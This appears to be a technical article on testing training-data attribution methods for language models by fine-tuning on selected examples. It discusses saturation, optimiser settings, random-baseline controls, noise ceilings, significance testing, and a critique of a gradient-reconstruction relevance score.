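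Wei and colleagues' procedure differs from a fine-tuning test, which trains on the selected examples alone. To a first approximation, both give a result proportional to g · gᵢ. But in their procedure, the rest of the training data keeps the model from drifting as far as one that sees the same ten examples over and over, even after many epochs. Their results show how agreement changes with more training, but they do not give a number of steps to use in a fine-tuning test.

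Wei and colleagues made two practical changes. They subtracted a small fraction of an example's loss from the loss of every batch, instead of deleting the example, so that the result would not depend on which batch contained it. They also subtracted the average over all the runs that left something out, rather than the result of training on the full dataset. The full-dataset correction had left an offset that varied from epoch to epoch, which made the results for two of the datasets very noisy.

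The experiments covered tables of numbers, images and text:

| Dataset | Model | Original learning rate | Rate for further training | Longest further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Strength and Energy Efficiency | Network with two hidden layers | 0.3 | 0.03 | 500 epochs |
| FICO Challenge (credit) | Same | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables (income) | Same | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 25 epochs |
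| CIFAR-10 (images) | ResNet-9 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | BERT | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 1 epoch |

They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the others, and averaged every result over 100 random seeds. BERT alone required 5,000 training runs of about 12 minutes each, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

For each test instance, they then compared the measured effects with the scores from eight attribution methods, using the cosine similarity between the two lists (this is separate from the cosine between gradients that some methods use as a score). Cosine similarity reflects the sign and relative size of the effects but ignores the overall scale, which differs between methods. It is stricter than Pearson correlation, which ignores a constant offset. Spearman correlation gave similar results.

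Gradient dot products initially had some of the highest agreement of any method, but their agreement fell as training continued. Cosine scores followed the same pattern, generally with lower agreement, and DataInf behaved like the dot product. Wei and colleagues suggest that agreement fades faster when the final model is further from convergence, because its parameters then move more.

For two of the influence-function methods, CG and LiSSA (named for how they approximate the inverse Hessian), agreement did not fall with more training and sometimes rose, but it never reached the peak of the first-order methods. Using curvature seems to help predict the effect of longer training, but the predictions are still not good. A single-model version of TRAK did poorly throughout. TRAK normally averages over many trained models, so this did not test the method at its best.

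Most of these runs used plain gradient steps. When Wei and colleagues switched to Adam for further training on the tabular data, the patterns were broadly the same. They do not report cosine scores overtaking dot products, which one might expect from the argument about step length. This is probably because each batch contained many examples. Removing one barely changes the batch's gradient, so Adam rescales the step by nearly the same amount with or without it, and the example's effect still depends on the length of its gradient. Cosine should have an advantage only when the selected examples make up the whole batch, as they do in a fine-tuning test.

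Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, the two datasets closest to modern uses. On SST-2, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero, with only one or two large values at either end, and the gradient scores did not reproduce this shape. On CIFAR-10, the measured effects had a long tail of helpful examples and hardly any harmful ones. Wei and colleagues could not fully explain the poor agreement.

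The SST-2 results also bear on the complaint that attribution methods keep returning the same outliers. The same two of the 50 training examples, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest effects on almost every test sentence. These effects were measured by further training, without any attribution score, so some examples may really have a large effect on almost everything, at least when there are this few candidates.

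Averaging over more seeds always improved agreement, but 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the benefit of 100. For BERT, using that many would reduce the compute to between 100 and 200 GPU-hours. The comparison took each method at its best point during further training, so it doesn't show how well a method does at a duration fixed in advance.

To check that further training measures something useful, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they were going to leave out, and tested whether the measured effects could identify them. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks above an unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After one epoch it was 0.995 on SST-2, 0.758 on FICO and 0.627 on Folktables. Gradient scores agreed very poorly with the measured effects on SST-2, and the high figure there suggests that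 this was a failure of the scores and not just noise in the measurements.

### Saturation

A language model turns a raw score for each token into a probability. When it trains on a token that it predicts with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. Its size, 1 − p, is the error signal, which scales the gradient that reaches the rest of the model. The error signal is 0.5 for a token predicted at 0.5 and 0.01 for a token predicted at 0.99, so the second token's gradient is 50 times smaller, other things being equal.

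Suppose a model learned a fact from one training document and now gives the key word in that document a probability of 0.99. Another document, which the model has never seen, states the same fact in unfamiliar wording, and the model gives the key word there a probability of 0.5. With plain gradient steps, training on the unseen document could have around 50 times the effect of training on the real source. The test would correctly measure what the model can still learn from each document, but it would be completely misleading as evidence of where the model learned the fact.

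The test instance can be saturated as well. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, the test gradient is small too, and the two factors multiply. In a minimal model with a single adjustable score and two possible answers, a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the log-likelihood of an answer by 0.025 from a starting probability of 0.5, but by only 0.00001 from 0.99, which is about 2,500 times less. Saturation of the test instance does not change the order of the candidates, but it makes their effects harder to distinguish from noise.

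Rescaling the step does not solve the problem. A fresh Adam step is as long on a saturated document as on any other, but the document's gradient comes mostly from whatever the model has not yet learned, such as an unusual name or a date. The step then trains the model on that detail and hardly at all on the fact.

Evidence from real models is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Garima and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full TracIn calculation better than scores from the last checkpoint, where the gradients were small. Chang and colleagues found that the top results included fewer passages stating the fact when it appeared in at least 10,000 C4 passages than when it was moderately common. In one case, the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, but the top result was a listing for a recording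 by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such common facts early and that the gradients then shrank, but they also point to ambiguous prompts in the dataset. Schoenegger and Roth cannot rule out that some examples with strong word overlap had little influence during training because of saturation.

A weak result is therefore poor evidence that an example did not matter. Reporting the model's loss on each selected example before the step would help, because an example with almost no loss had little chance of showing an effect. If earlier checkpoints exist, repeating the test on one may reveal an effect that has since disappeared. However, that result describes the earlier model, and a few checkpoints can still miss the moment when the model learned the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises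 the same concern about TracIn's use of selected checkpoints.

### Choosing the settings

**Learning rate.** A tenth of the original peak rate is a reasonable first choice. Schoenegger and Roth used it, as did Wei and colleagues for most of their datasets. The effect of a given rate depends heavily on the optimiser. With 10 million trainable parameters and a rate of 0.00001, the first Adam step moves the parameters a total distance of about 0.03. A plain gradient-descent step on a gradient of length 1 moves them 0.00001, about 3,000 times less.

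Halving the learning rate is a simple check on the step size. If the step is small enough, the change in log-likelihood should halve too. In the toy model, halving the rate from 0.01 to 0.005 for example B increases the improvement from 0.055 to 0.089, a clear sign that the first rate was too high. Garima and colleagues suggest comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted change, which also works if the prediction uses the optimiser's real update.

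Training on the test instance itself is also a useful check, because it should make the original prediction more likely. In 98.49% of cases, the log-likelihood rose more when Schoenegger and Roth did this than when they trained on a random example. A low figure would mean that the step is too large, too small to register or wrong in some other way. A high figure does not guarantee that the learning rate suits every selection, since some have much larger gradients.

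Steps can also be too small for the weights' number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to such a weight can leave it unchanged. Keeping the trainable weights in 32-bit precision during the test avoids this.

One training step is the best default for measuring how the finished model responds to a selection. More steps may be appropriate for testing influence functions, which aim to predict more than the immediate slope, but the model will start to memorise a small selection. If more steps are used, it is better to report results at several points, such as after 1, 3 and 10 steps, because the ranking of methods can change. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. The effect may be too small to measure after too little training, and it no longer describes the original model after too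 much.

**Optimiser state.** Plain gradient steps need no stored state and are the easiest to interpret. A restored Adam state is closer to how the model was trained, but it is often unavailable to someone who downloaded only the weights. LESS also needs this state for its Adam updates, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes how LESS takes both running averages from the stored optimiser state. Xia and colleagues get these averages from a short warm-up run. The test could do the same, but the warm-up should not change the model that the test starts from.

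A restored state also carries momentum from earlier batches, so the model moves even if the new examples have no gradient at all. Prediction support largely cancels this movement because the random step includes it too, but a tail-patch score without a random baseline still contains it. Weight decay causes the same problem because it shrinks the weights at every step regardless of the data, so it is best switched off. Every step has to begin from the same saved state, and reports should name the optimiser. Schoenegger and Roth specify the learning rate and batch for their test step but not the optimiser, although their original fine-tuning used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

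**LoRA or full updates.** The step should normally train the same parameters that the attribution scores cover. If the scores come from LoRA gradients, updating the whole model would also test the effect of weights that the scores don't cover. BM25 doesn't use the model's parameters, so either choice works, but all the methods in a comparison need the same one. Wei and colleagues updated all the weights and suggest LoRA as a way to use fewer computing resources.

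If the model already has a trained LoRA adapter, the test should use it. A new adapter normally starts with its matrix B at zero so that it does not change the model's output. This makes the gradient for its other matrix, A, zero, so the first step trains only B. The effect of that step depends partly on the random starting values in A, so a test with a new adapter should use the same starting values for the selected and the random examples.

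## Controls, noise and sample size

Even with sensible settings, a positive result can have several explanations. The original prediction may become more likely because the attribution scores found the right examples. But the selection may also contain a few examples that affect every output, the random examples may have been unusually unhelpful, or the experimenter may have tried many combinations and noticed the one that worked. Most controls that distinguish these cases need a few extra training steps but no retraining.

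### Train on the test instance itself

A positive control is a case where the effect has to appear if the test works at all. The simplest is to take the usual fine-tuning step on the test instance itself (the prompt with its original prediction) instead of the selected examples, and compare the result with a step on a random example.

Schoenegger and Roth ran this control to check that their settings were appropriate and that they were not just measuring noise. The success rate for log-likelihood was 98.49%, and the step on the test instance led to a larger Jensen–Shannon divergence than a step on a random example in 96.28% of cases.

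The small-step approximation predicts figures this high. A plain step on the test instance changes the log-likelihood by about η(g · g), which cannot be negative. A random example can raise it more only if its gradient is longer than the test gradient and points partly the same way. This happens most easily when the model is already confident in its output, because the test gradient is then short. The divergence ignores the direction of the change, so a random example can score higher by moving the prediction further in any direction, which may be why the second figure is lower.

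A success rate near 50% means the step has no measurable effect. The learning rate may be too low, the number format may be rounding the update away, or the code may be evaluating the old copy of the model. If the output becomes less likely after the step, the step is too large or has the wrong sign. If the control fails only on long outputs, the code may be cutting off the text before training on it.

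Passing the control, which fine-tunes on the test example itself, shows that the step size is adequate and that the measure detects more than noise. It isn't evidence for the attribution scores, because the control doesn't use them. It is also the easiest case, since the test gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself. An example with an equally long gradient and a cosine of 0.05 would have a twentieth of the effect, which the test might miss.

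A harder version of this control mixes the test instance with 24 random examples and compares fine-tuning on that batch with fine-tuning on 25 random examples. The test instance then supplies only 1/25 of the averaged gradient. If the batch containing it no longer reliably outperforms the random batch, the experiment would probably also fail to detect a single good example in a selection of 25.

### Measure the noise floor

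The negative control uses a second random batch in place of the selected examples. Its prediction support should average zero across test instances, and the spread around zero shows how much support varies by chance. If the average clearly differs from zero, the procedure is treating the two random batches differently, for instance because the optimiser's state carries over from one step to the next.

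Prediction shift needs this control even more, because its average is not 1 when the selected examples have no more effect than random ones. Suppose the divergence is four times as large for one random batch as for another. The ratio is 4 or 0.25, depending on which batch is treated as the selection, and the average of the two is about 2.1. An average shift of 2 could therefore come from noise alone.

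Raw effects without a baseline are hard to interpret at all. Berdoz and colleagues, in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measured how much a step on random training examples changed the likelihood of generated text, ignoring the direction of the change:

| Number of random examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
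| Wikipedia model | 1.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg model | 42.9% | 46.5% | 45.6% | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 42.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples selected by TrackStar changed the likelihood by 8.9% on Wikipedia and 56.2% on Gutenberg. Random examples produce nearly all of the Wikipedia change and most of the Gutenberg change, so the sixfold difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of TrackStar's relative effect. The change produced by random examples on Wikipedia also grows more than fivefold between one example and twenty, so each number of examples needs its own random baseline.

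Length probably explains part of the gap between the two models. The Wikipedia prompts produced standalone sentences, while the Gutenberg prompts were sentences from books, which the model continued. Tiny changes add up over a long passage, so a step that raises the log-probability of each token by 0.003 makes a 150-token passage 57% more likely. The Gutenberg model also trained on only 2 million tokens, compared with 230 million for the Wikipedia model, and may be less stable.

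Berdoz and colleagues note that random examples scored lowest at every k, and take this as a sign that the measure is robust to noise. The evidence for the comparison with TrackStar on Wikipedia is thin, because the margin at k = 10 is 0.1 percentage points, averaged over 25 generated texts.

Each test instance should get its own random examples. If all test instances share one random batch, a single odd example in it shifts every support score in the same direction, and adding test instances does not reduce this error. Averaging five draws per test instance also cuts the noise from the baseline by more than half. Schoenegger and Roth average five random selections for their gradient-based relevance score, although their formula for support has only one random subset. Every attribution method in the comparison can share the extra steps, which keeps the added compute manageable.

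A random baseline can also be too easy to beat. If the test instance is a maths question and most of the dataset is not about maths, almost any maths problem will probably do better than a random example. A stricter baseline draws random examples of the same task, language and length. If the selected examples do no better than these, the ranking picks out the right kind of text but not the particular examples that matter.

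### Compare with other ways of choosing examples

**Lowest-ranked examples.** When scores are signed, fine-tuning on the examples that most oppose the output should lower its likelihood, and fine-tuning on those with scores near zero should have little effect. If the top and bottom of the ranking both raise the output's likelihood, the scores may reflect how far an example moves the model but not in which direction. If the bottom helps and the top hurts, the sign convention is the first thing to check. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues choose the bottom examples by raw score, not absolute value, to keep opposing examples separate from irrelevant ones. BM25 scores are never negative, so BM25 can only provide irrelevant examples for this control.

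Ranking the training examples by gradient norm gives a control list that is the same for every test instance. If fine-tuning on the top examples from this list supports the predictions as well as fine-tuning on the attribution method's selections does, the method may simply be finding examples that change the model a lot.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) found this behaviour in an image classifier. Very few training images had extremely long gradients, but influence functions and gradient dot products ranked only those images as most relevant, often from the wrong class. Across all experiments with images, text and tables, the top-ranked example belonged to the predicted class 37% of the time for influence functions, 70% for dot products and 99.6% for gradient cosine, which does not depend on gradient length.

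An attribution score can find planted examples using gradient length alone. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, gave some training examples wrong labels and tested whether attribution could find them. Self-influence, the dot product of an example's gradient with itself, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.7948. Ranking by gradient length gave the same figure, because self-influence is the square of that length and so produces the same order. A version of self-influence that corrected for curvature did slightly worse, at 0.7805. All three beat ranking by loss (0.7045), so the gradients did contain some information about the labels, but neither attribution score did better than gradient length.

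Normalising gradients before computing scores, as Schoenegger and Roth do, removes the effect of gradient length on the ranking. Length still affects the test, because a plain training step uses the gradients at full length. A good additional control is to test the examples selected for one output on a different output. This keeps the examples and their gradient lengths the same but breaks the match with the test instance. If these examples work as well as the ones selected for that output, the selections are not specific to the outputs they are meant to explain.

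In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) describe BM25, which scores examples by word overlap, as the standard baseline for tracing facts. BM25 normally discards very common words, but they kept these words because some of their test sentences differ only in a word such as "not". The same precaution makes sense when the original prediction is a short answer like "no".

If fine-tuning on examples selected by BM25 gives as much support as fine-tuning on those selected by a gradient-based method, the test shows no benefit from using the model's gradients. The gradient-based scores could still be better at identifying which examples the model learned from during training, since fine-tuning the finished model does not measure this directly.

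### Randomise the model's weights

Attribution scores are supposed to describe a particular trained model, so they should change if its weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a way to check this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. An explanation that stays the same is probably generic and reveals little about how the model makes decisions, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods.

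Hanawa and colleagues adapted the check to rankings of training examples. They scored the training examples once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialised one, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets. The correlation should be close to zero. Methods that compare raw inputs have a correlation of exactly 1, as BM25 would, because they never use the model. Some methods that compare the network's internal activations passed on most datasets but had correlations above 0.7 on handwritten digits or a table of vehicle data. All five gradient-based methods passed.

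Passing a randomisation check means little by itself. Influence functions passed, even though their top example came from the wrong class most of the time. Scores from a random number generator would pass too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a similar point about saliency maps, where adding noise to an explanation makes it look more sensitive to randomisation. It concludes that the check can show whether randomisation has an effect, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

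The fine-tuning test allows a more direct randomisation check, in which a model with randomised weights ranks the training examples and the real model is fine-tuned on the resulting selection. That selection should give clearly less support than one made with the trained weights. If both give the same support, the ranking probably depends on wording and network architecture rather than on anything the model learned.

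The randomised selection may still beat random examples even if the control is working. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) argues that gradients from an untrained model can still point in directions that reduce the loss, which makes them informative for attribution. Texts that share many words will tend to have similar gradients even in an untrained network. The same study suggests using the pretrained checkpoint from before fine-tuning as another substitute for the trained model. As a control, that checkpoint shows whether a ranking depends on what the model learned during fine-tuning.

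### Estimate the noise ceiling

A method can score poorly because it is bad or because the measurement is too noisy for any method to do well. A noise ceiling estimates how high a perfect method could score.

Nautiyal ran into this problem when fine-tuning Pythia-160M, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The evaluation measured the rank correlation between the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data and the outputs predicted from the attribution scores. The best method reached about 0.07. But the noise ceiling, estimated from ten subsets, was 0.167 ± 0.321, so even a perfect method might have scored around zero. On a small transformer trained from scratch, the best methods reached about 0.64.

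Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs and barely depends on any single fine-tuning example. The models in Schoenegger and Roth's experiment were also pretrained and then fine-tuned with LoRA, so individual examples may have had little effect there too.

Estimating the ceiling on a method's correlation in the fine-tuning test requires only calculating support for the same selections a second time, with different random examples, and correlating the two lists across test instances. If the correlation between repeats is r, a perfect predictor of the underlying effect would have a correlation of about √r with either list. With r = 0.36, the ceiling is 0.6, so a correlation of 0.5 is a good result. Averaging more random draws raises the ceiling.

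### Compare methods on the same test instances

Support varies a lot between test instances, because a short, confident answer has little room to become more likely, while the probability of a long response can change considerably. A comparison of two methods should therefore use the same instances for both and analyse the difference in support on each instance. If both methods are measured against the same random draws, the baseline cancels and leaves log pₐ(y|x) − log p_b(y|x), where a and b are the two selections. The random baseline is still needed to show that a method beats random selection, even though comparing two methods doesn't require it.

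A bootstrap over test instances gives a confidence interval for the average difference. With 1,000 instances, each repetition draws 1,000 with replacement and calculates their average difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval.

Li and colleagues report such intervals for tail-patch scores over 1,000 prompts. On a 7-billion-parameter model, an existing method, LoGRA, scored 0.546% ± 0.04, and a version of LoRIF that needs much less storage scored 0.495% ± 0.05. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the methods differ. Both methods were tested on the same prompts, and prompts that are easy for one are probably easy for the other, so an interval for the paired difference could be much narrower. Li and colleagues calculate paired intervals in a separate experiment on removing data, and warn that its ten test passages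 leave substantial uncertainty.

The bootstrap has to resample test instances, not individual training steps. For each selection strategy, Schoenegger and Roth's design produces 36 related results per test instance (three models, three attribution methods and four values of k). In the worst case, if all 36 rise and fall together, treating them as independent would make the interval six times too narrow. Nautiyal uses a hierarchical bootstrap for a similar reason, resampling whole training runs first and then the data within each run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training on the same data can produce different models, so results from a single model apply only to that model.

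### A worked example: 118 out of 200

Suppose that support is positive for 118 of 200 test instances, or 59%. If the selection were no better than random examples, each instance would be like a coin toss. The expected number of positive results would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The observed number is 18 higher, so

z = 18 / 7.1 ≈ 2.5

This calculation is called a sign test. A result at least this far from 100 in either direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real. But it is weak, since random examples did better for 82 of the 200 outputs, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share of positive results runs from about 52% to 66%. Someone using one of these selections as an explanation could not be confident that it supports the output better than random documents would.

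The value of z depends on the sample size as well as the effect. With 20,000 test instances, z would be 2.8 even if just 51% were positive. With 25 instances, the number of Wikipedia texts in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, at least 18 would have to be positive to reach the usual 5% significance level. The table shows roughly how many instances a sign test needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at that level.

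| True share with positive support | Test instances needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 30 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 59% | 240 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

The sign test ignores the size of each change. If the 118 positive results averaged +0.02 and the 82 negative ones averaged −0.05, the mean support would be about −0.009, even though most results were positive. This pattern is plausible when the model is already confident in its outputs. The mean or median support should therefore be reported alongside the count of positive results.

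The coin-toss assumption holds when each selection is compared with one random batch, but it can fail when the baseline is an average of several. If fine-tuning on a random batch usually has little effect but occasionally does serious damage, the rare bad batches lower the average, and a random batch beats it more than half the time. One solution is to rank the selection among the individual random batches. With 19 random batches, an uninformative selection has a 5% chance of ranking first, so this ranking can also provide evidence about a single test instance.

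### Allow for the number of comparisons

Trying many methods makes a lucky result likely. Schoenegger and Roth's benchmark covers 63 combinations of attribution method and selection strategy at each of four values of k, or 252 in total. If none differed from random selection, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 13 significant results on average.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Suppose the 118 positive results came from the best of 12 combinations (three attribution methods at four values of k). The threshold then falls from 5% to about 0.4%, so 118 positive results are no longer enough and 121 would be needed. The correction is somewhat too strict here because the top five examples include the top one, so results at different k are not independent. Choosing a single k in advance for the main comparison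 avoids much of the problem.

Nautiyal follows a stricter procedure in a separate experiment, which uses attribution scores to identify the source of a prediction's data. The criteria, fixed in advance, required a reliable effect, with accuracy at least 10 percentage points above random and 5 points above the best simple baseline. The method met these criteria on three of four datasets, and those three results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

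Li and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size by hand so that the updates were large enough to matter without the model collapsing. This is reasonable for large models, but trying several rates and keeping the one that best separates the methods amounts to running several tests and reporting only one. Choosing the settings on a separate set of test instances, or with the positive control alone, prevents this.

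### What to report

A reader can judge a fine-tuning test if the report includes:

- the number of test instances, how they were chosen, and the typical length and starting probability of the outputs
- the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and trained parameters, and how the experimenters chose them
- the success rate of the positive control, at the values of k used in the main test
- the number of random draws per test instance, any matching by task or length, and the spread of support between random batches
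- support for the selection and for each control, with the share of positive results, the median and a bootstrap interval
- paired differences between methods at the same k
- every method, strategy and k that the experimenters tried, including the unsuccessful ones, and which comparison they chose in advance

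## Scoring a selection's relevance without training

Selection relevance measures how closely a weighted mix of the selected examples' gradients can match the test instance's gradient. Schoenegger and Roth, who check this score with the fine-tuning test, reason that documents relevant to an output should together produce a similar gradient, while outliers that affect every output, or several copies of one document, should leave a large error.

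### Rebuilding the test gradient

For one test instance, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Collect the gradient g of the loss on the test instance and the gradients g₁ to gₖ of the loss on the selected examples.
2. Find the weights t₁ to tₖ that bring the mix t₁g₁ + … + tₖgₖ as close as possible to g. This is ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution.
3. Adjust the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one. The adjustment adds the same amount to every weight (or subtracts it), and any weight that would end up below zero becomes zero.
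4. Use the adjusted weights to calculate the rebuilt gradient ĝ, and subtract it from g to get the error.
5. Divide the squared length of g by the squared length of the error, and convert the result to decibels:

selection relevance = 10 log₁₀ ( |g|² / |g − ĝ|² )

At +10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the test gradient's squared length, and at −10 dB it is ten times the squared length. To score a whole strategy, the formula averages the squared lengths and the squared errors before dividing, so a few test instances with very large errors can lower the score considerably. For BM25's selections, Schoenegger and Roth use the gradients they stored for DataInf.

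They give a reason for each constraint in step 3. Negative weights would let irrelevant examples cancel each other out, and they want every example in a selection to count as evidence in the same direction. Without constraints, about 39% of the weights were negative. Making the weights sum to one lets a reader read them as shares of importance, such as 60% for one document and 40% for another. Adjusting a closed-form solution also avoids running an optimiser for each selection and checking that it has converged.

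But the sum-to-one constraint also prevents the weights from shrinking long gradients to fit a short one. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and the two selected gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 10). Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 0, which rebuild the test gradient exactly. These weights sum to only 0.5, so step 3 adds 0.25 to each. The rebuilt gradient becomes (1.5, 2.5), the squared error is 0.5² + 2.5² = 6.5, and the score is −8.1 dB. Most of the error comes from the second example, which least squares had left out.

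Step 3 doesn't find the best weights that meet the constraints, either. In this example, those are about 0.98 and 0.02, which would score +0.2 dB. The adjustment ignores gradient length, so it adds as much weight to a long, irrelevant gradient as to a short one. When the gradients are long, their least-squares weights are small, so the added amount outweighs them and every weight ends up close to 1/k. This seems to have happened in the experiment. About 99% of the adjusted weights were above zero, and the square root of the sum of their squares averaged 0.34, compared with 0.32 for ten equal weights.

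If the sum-to-one constraint is only there to show shares of importance, it is simpler to fit non-negative weights, calculate the score, and then divide the weights by their sum. Schoenegger and Roth tried versions without the constraint in preliminary experiments and found no substantial differences in the final rankings.

### What zero decibels means

At 0 dB, the squared error equals the squared length of the test gradient, which is the error a vector of zeros would give. Schoenegger and Roth interpret a score below zero as a sign that the selection conveys no relevant information, and a score above zero as a sign that it contains non-redundant information.

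The arithmetic is simplest for a selection of one example, whose weight must be 1. If the test gradient has length 1, and the selected gradient has length r and a cosine of c with it, the squared error is

1 − 2rc + r²

This is below 1, and the score is positive, only if r is less than 2c.

| Length r | Cosine c | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −3.0 dB |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99 | −20.0 dB |
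| 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 | −0.04 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.04 dB |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +7.0 dB |

The example with r = 10 gets by far the worst score, even though its gradient points partly in the right direction. Its dot product with the test gradient is 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as the test gradient's dot product with itself. To a first approximation, a small plain training step on this example would therefore raise the output's likelihood as much as a step on the test instance. The example with r = 0.1 and c = 0 scores almost 20 dB higher, even though it is irrelevant and a step on it would not raise the output's likelihood.

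So a relevant selection can still score below zero. A score above zero is more informative because it requires a positive cosine. For a given cosine c, the best length is r = c, which leaves a squared error of 1 − c². A selection with a cosine of 0.1 can therefore score at most +0.04 dB, and a score of +3 dB requires a cosine of at least 0.71.

The same formula applies to larger selections if r and c describe the rebuilt gradient. The average of unrelated gradients is shorter than the gradients themselves, so the score also depends on k. For example, ten gradients of length 1, all at right angles to the test gradient and to each other, have an average of length 0.32 and score −0.4 dB, while one of them alone scores −3.0 dB.

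A selection can have a positive score even if its examples are redundant or mostly irrelevant. Ten near-copies of the test instance would score very highly because their gradients would all be nearly the same as its gradient. If only one of the ten examples is a near-copy and the others are unrelated, least squares gives the near-copy a weight of about 1 and the others weights of about 0. These weights already meet the constraints, so the nine unrelated examples barely affect the score.

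Negative scores can occur only because the weights must sum to one. Without that constraint, least squares could always set every weight to zero, and no selection would score below 0 dB.

### The ranking of selection strategies

The table shows the main results for selections of ten examples, averaged over the three models. "Most influential" and "least influential" refer to absolute scores, and λ sets the balance between attribution scores (λ = 0) and coverage (λ = 1).

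| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 dB | −22.28 dB | +22.24 dB |
| Most harmful | −22.50 dB | −21.79 dB | |
| Most helpful | −21.52 dB | −21.81 dB | |
| AIDE | −20.70 dB | −20.39 dB | +22.08 dB |
| Most influential, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 dB | −20.21 dB | +30.00 dB |
| Most influential, λ = 1 | −19.54 dB | −19.28 dB | +15.50 dB |
| DIVINE, most influential | −17.31 dB | −19.63 dB | +23.77 dB |
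| Random | −2.57 dB | −2.57 dB | −2.57 dB |
| Least influential | −0.14 dB | −0.14 dB | −1.01 dB |

For both gradient-based methods, DataInf and LESS, the examples with the highest absolute scores do worst and those with scores closest to zero do best. Random examples beat every selection from the top of either method's ranking by more than 14 dB. None of the gradient-based selections reaches 0 dB on average, while the selections from the top of the BM25 ranking are well above it.

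Schoenegger and Roth (2026) state in *Responsible NLP Checklist* that every strategy except random selection is deterministic. Repeating a deterministic strategy would therefore select the same examples, but a different sample of test instances would still change the averages. The gaps of 20 dB are too large for that change to matter much, while gaps of a few tenths of a decibel may well be noise.

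The least influential examples also score best among the gradient-based rankings when Schoenegger and Roth combine the results for selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25. The combined figures are consistent with an area under the curve from k = 1 to k = 25, so a constant score of 0 dB would give an area of 24, or 13.8 dB. Random selection's combined figure of +10.95 dB is therefore still worse than that of a vector of zeros.

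BM25's +22.24 dB is very high. Taken at face value, it means the squared error is only 0.6% of the test gradient's squared length, which requires a cosine of at least 0.997. Texts that share only a topic and some vocabulary are unlikely to have gradients this similar. It is more plausible that some candidates are near-copies of test instances. Both samples come from the same dataset, and although they are disjoint, an entry in one can have almost the same text as an entry in the other.

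The averaging also favours high scores. The published averages match the results for individual models only if one averages the ratios before converting them to decibels. For BM25 with λ = 0.5, the Qwen model's score of +34.30 dB accounts for about 90% of the three-model average of +30.00 dB.

### Low influence or short gradients?

Schoenegger and Roth explain the success of the least influential examples by considering the effect of retraining the model without them. Examples with scores near zero should have the weakest effect on the parameters with respect to the test instance, so removing them is least likely to change the prediction. They therefore consider these examples more suitable than the others for explanations that support the prediction, though not necessarily good in absolute terms. Examples with large absolute scores, they suggest, are probably more useful for counterfactual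 explanations, which show what would change the output.

The formula does not measure the effect of removing examples. An example can leave a prediction unchanged because it is irrelevant, which is a poor reason to present it as support. Ten examples with zero gradients would score 0 dB and rank first in both gradient-based rankings, although a reader would learn nothing about the output from them.

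Gradient length is a simpler explanation, if the score uses gradients at their original lengths. Schoenegger and Roth normalise gradients before computing the dot products behind the attribution scores, but do not state whether they also normalise them when scoring selection relevance. The results make this very unlikely, because if every gradient had length 1, the rebuilt gradient could not be longer than 1, the squared error could not exceed 4, and no selection could score below −6.02 dB.

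A score of −22.87 dB means that the squared error is about 194 times the test gradient's squared length, so the error is about 14 times as long as the test gradient. The rebuilt gradient must then be at least about 13 times as long as the test gradient, whatever its direction. If all the rebuilt gradients were at right angles to the test gradient, lengths of 13.9, 0.90 and 0.18 times the test gradient's would reproduce the scores for the most influential, random and least influential selections. Differences in length alone could therefore produce this ranking, even if no selection were more relevant than another.

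The scores of the most helpful and most harmful examples support the same conclusion. The two groups should have opposite effects on the output, yet their scores differ by only 1 dB for DataInf and 0.02 dB for LESS. The score can barely distinguish helpful from harmful examples when the rebuilt gradient is much longer than the test gradient. If it is 12 times as long, changing the cosine between them from +0.1 to −0.1 lowers the score by just 0.14 dB.

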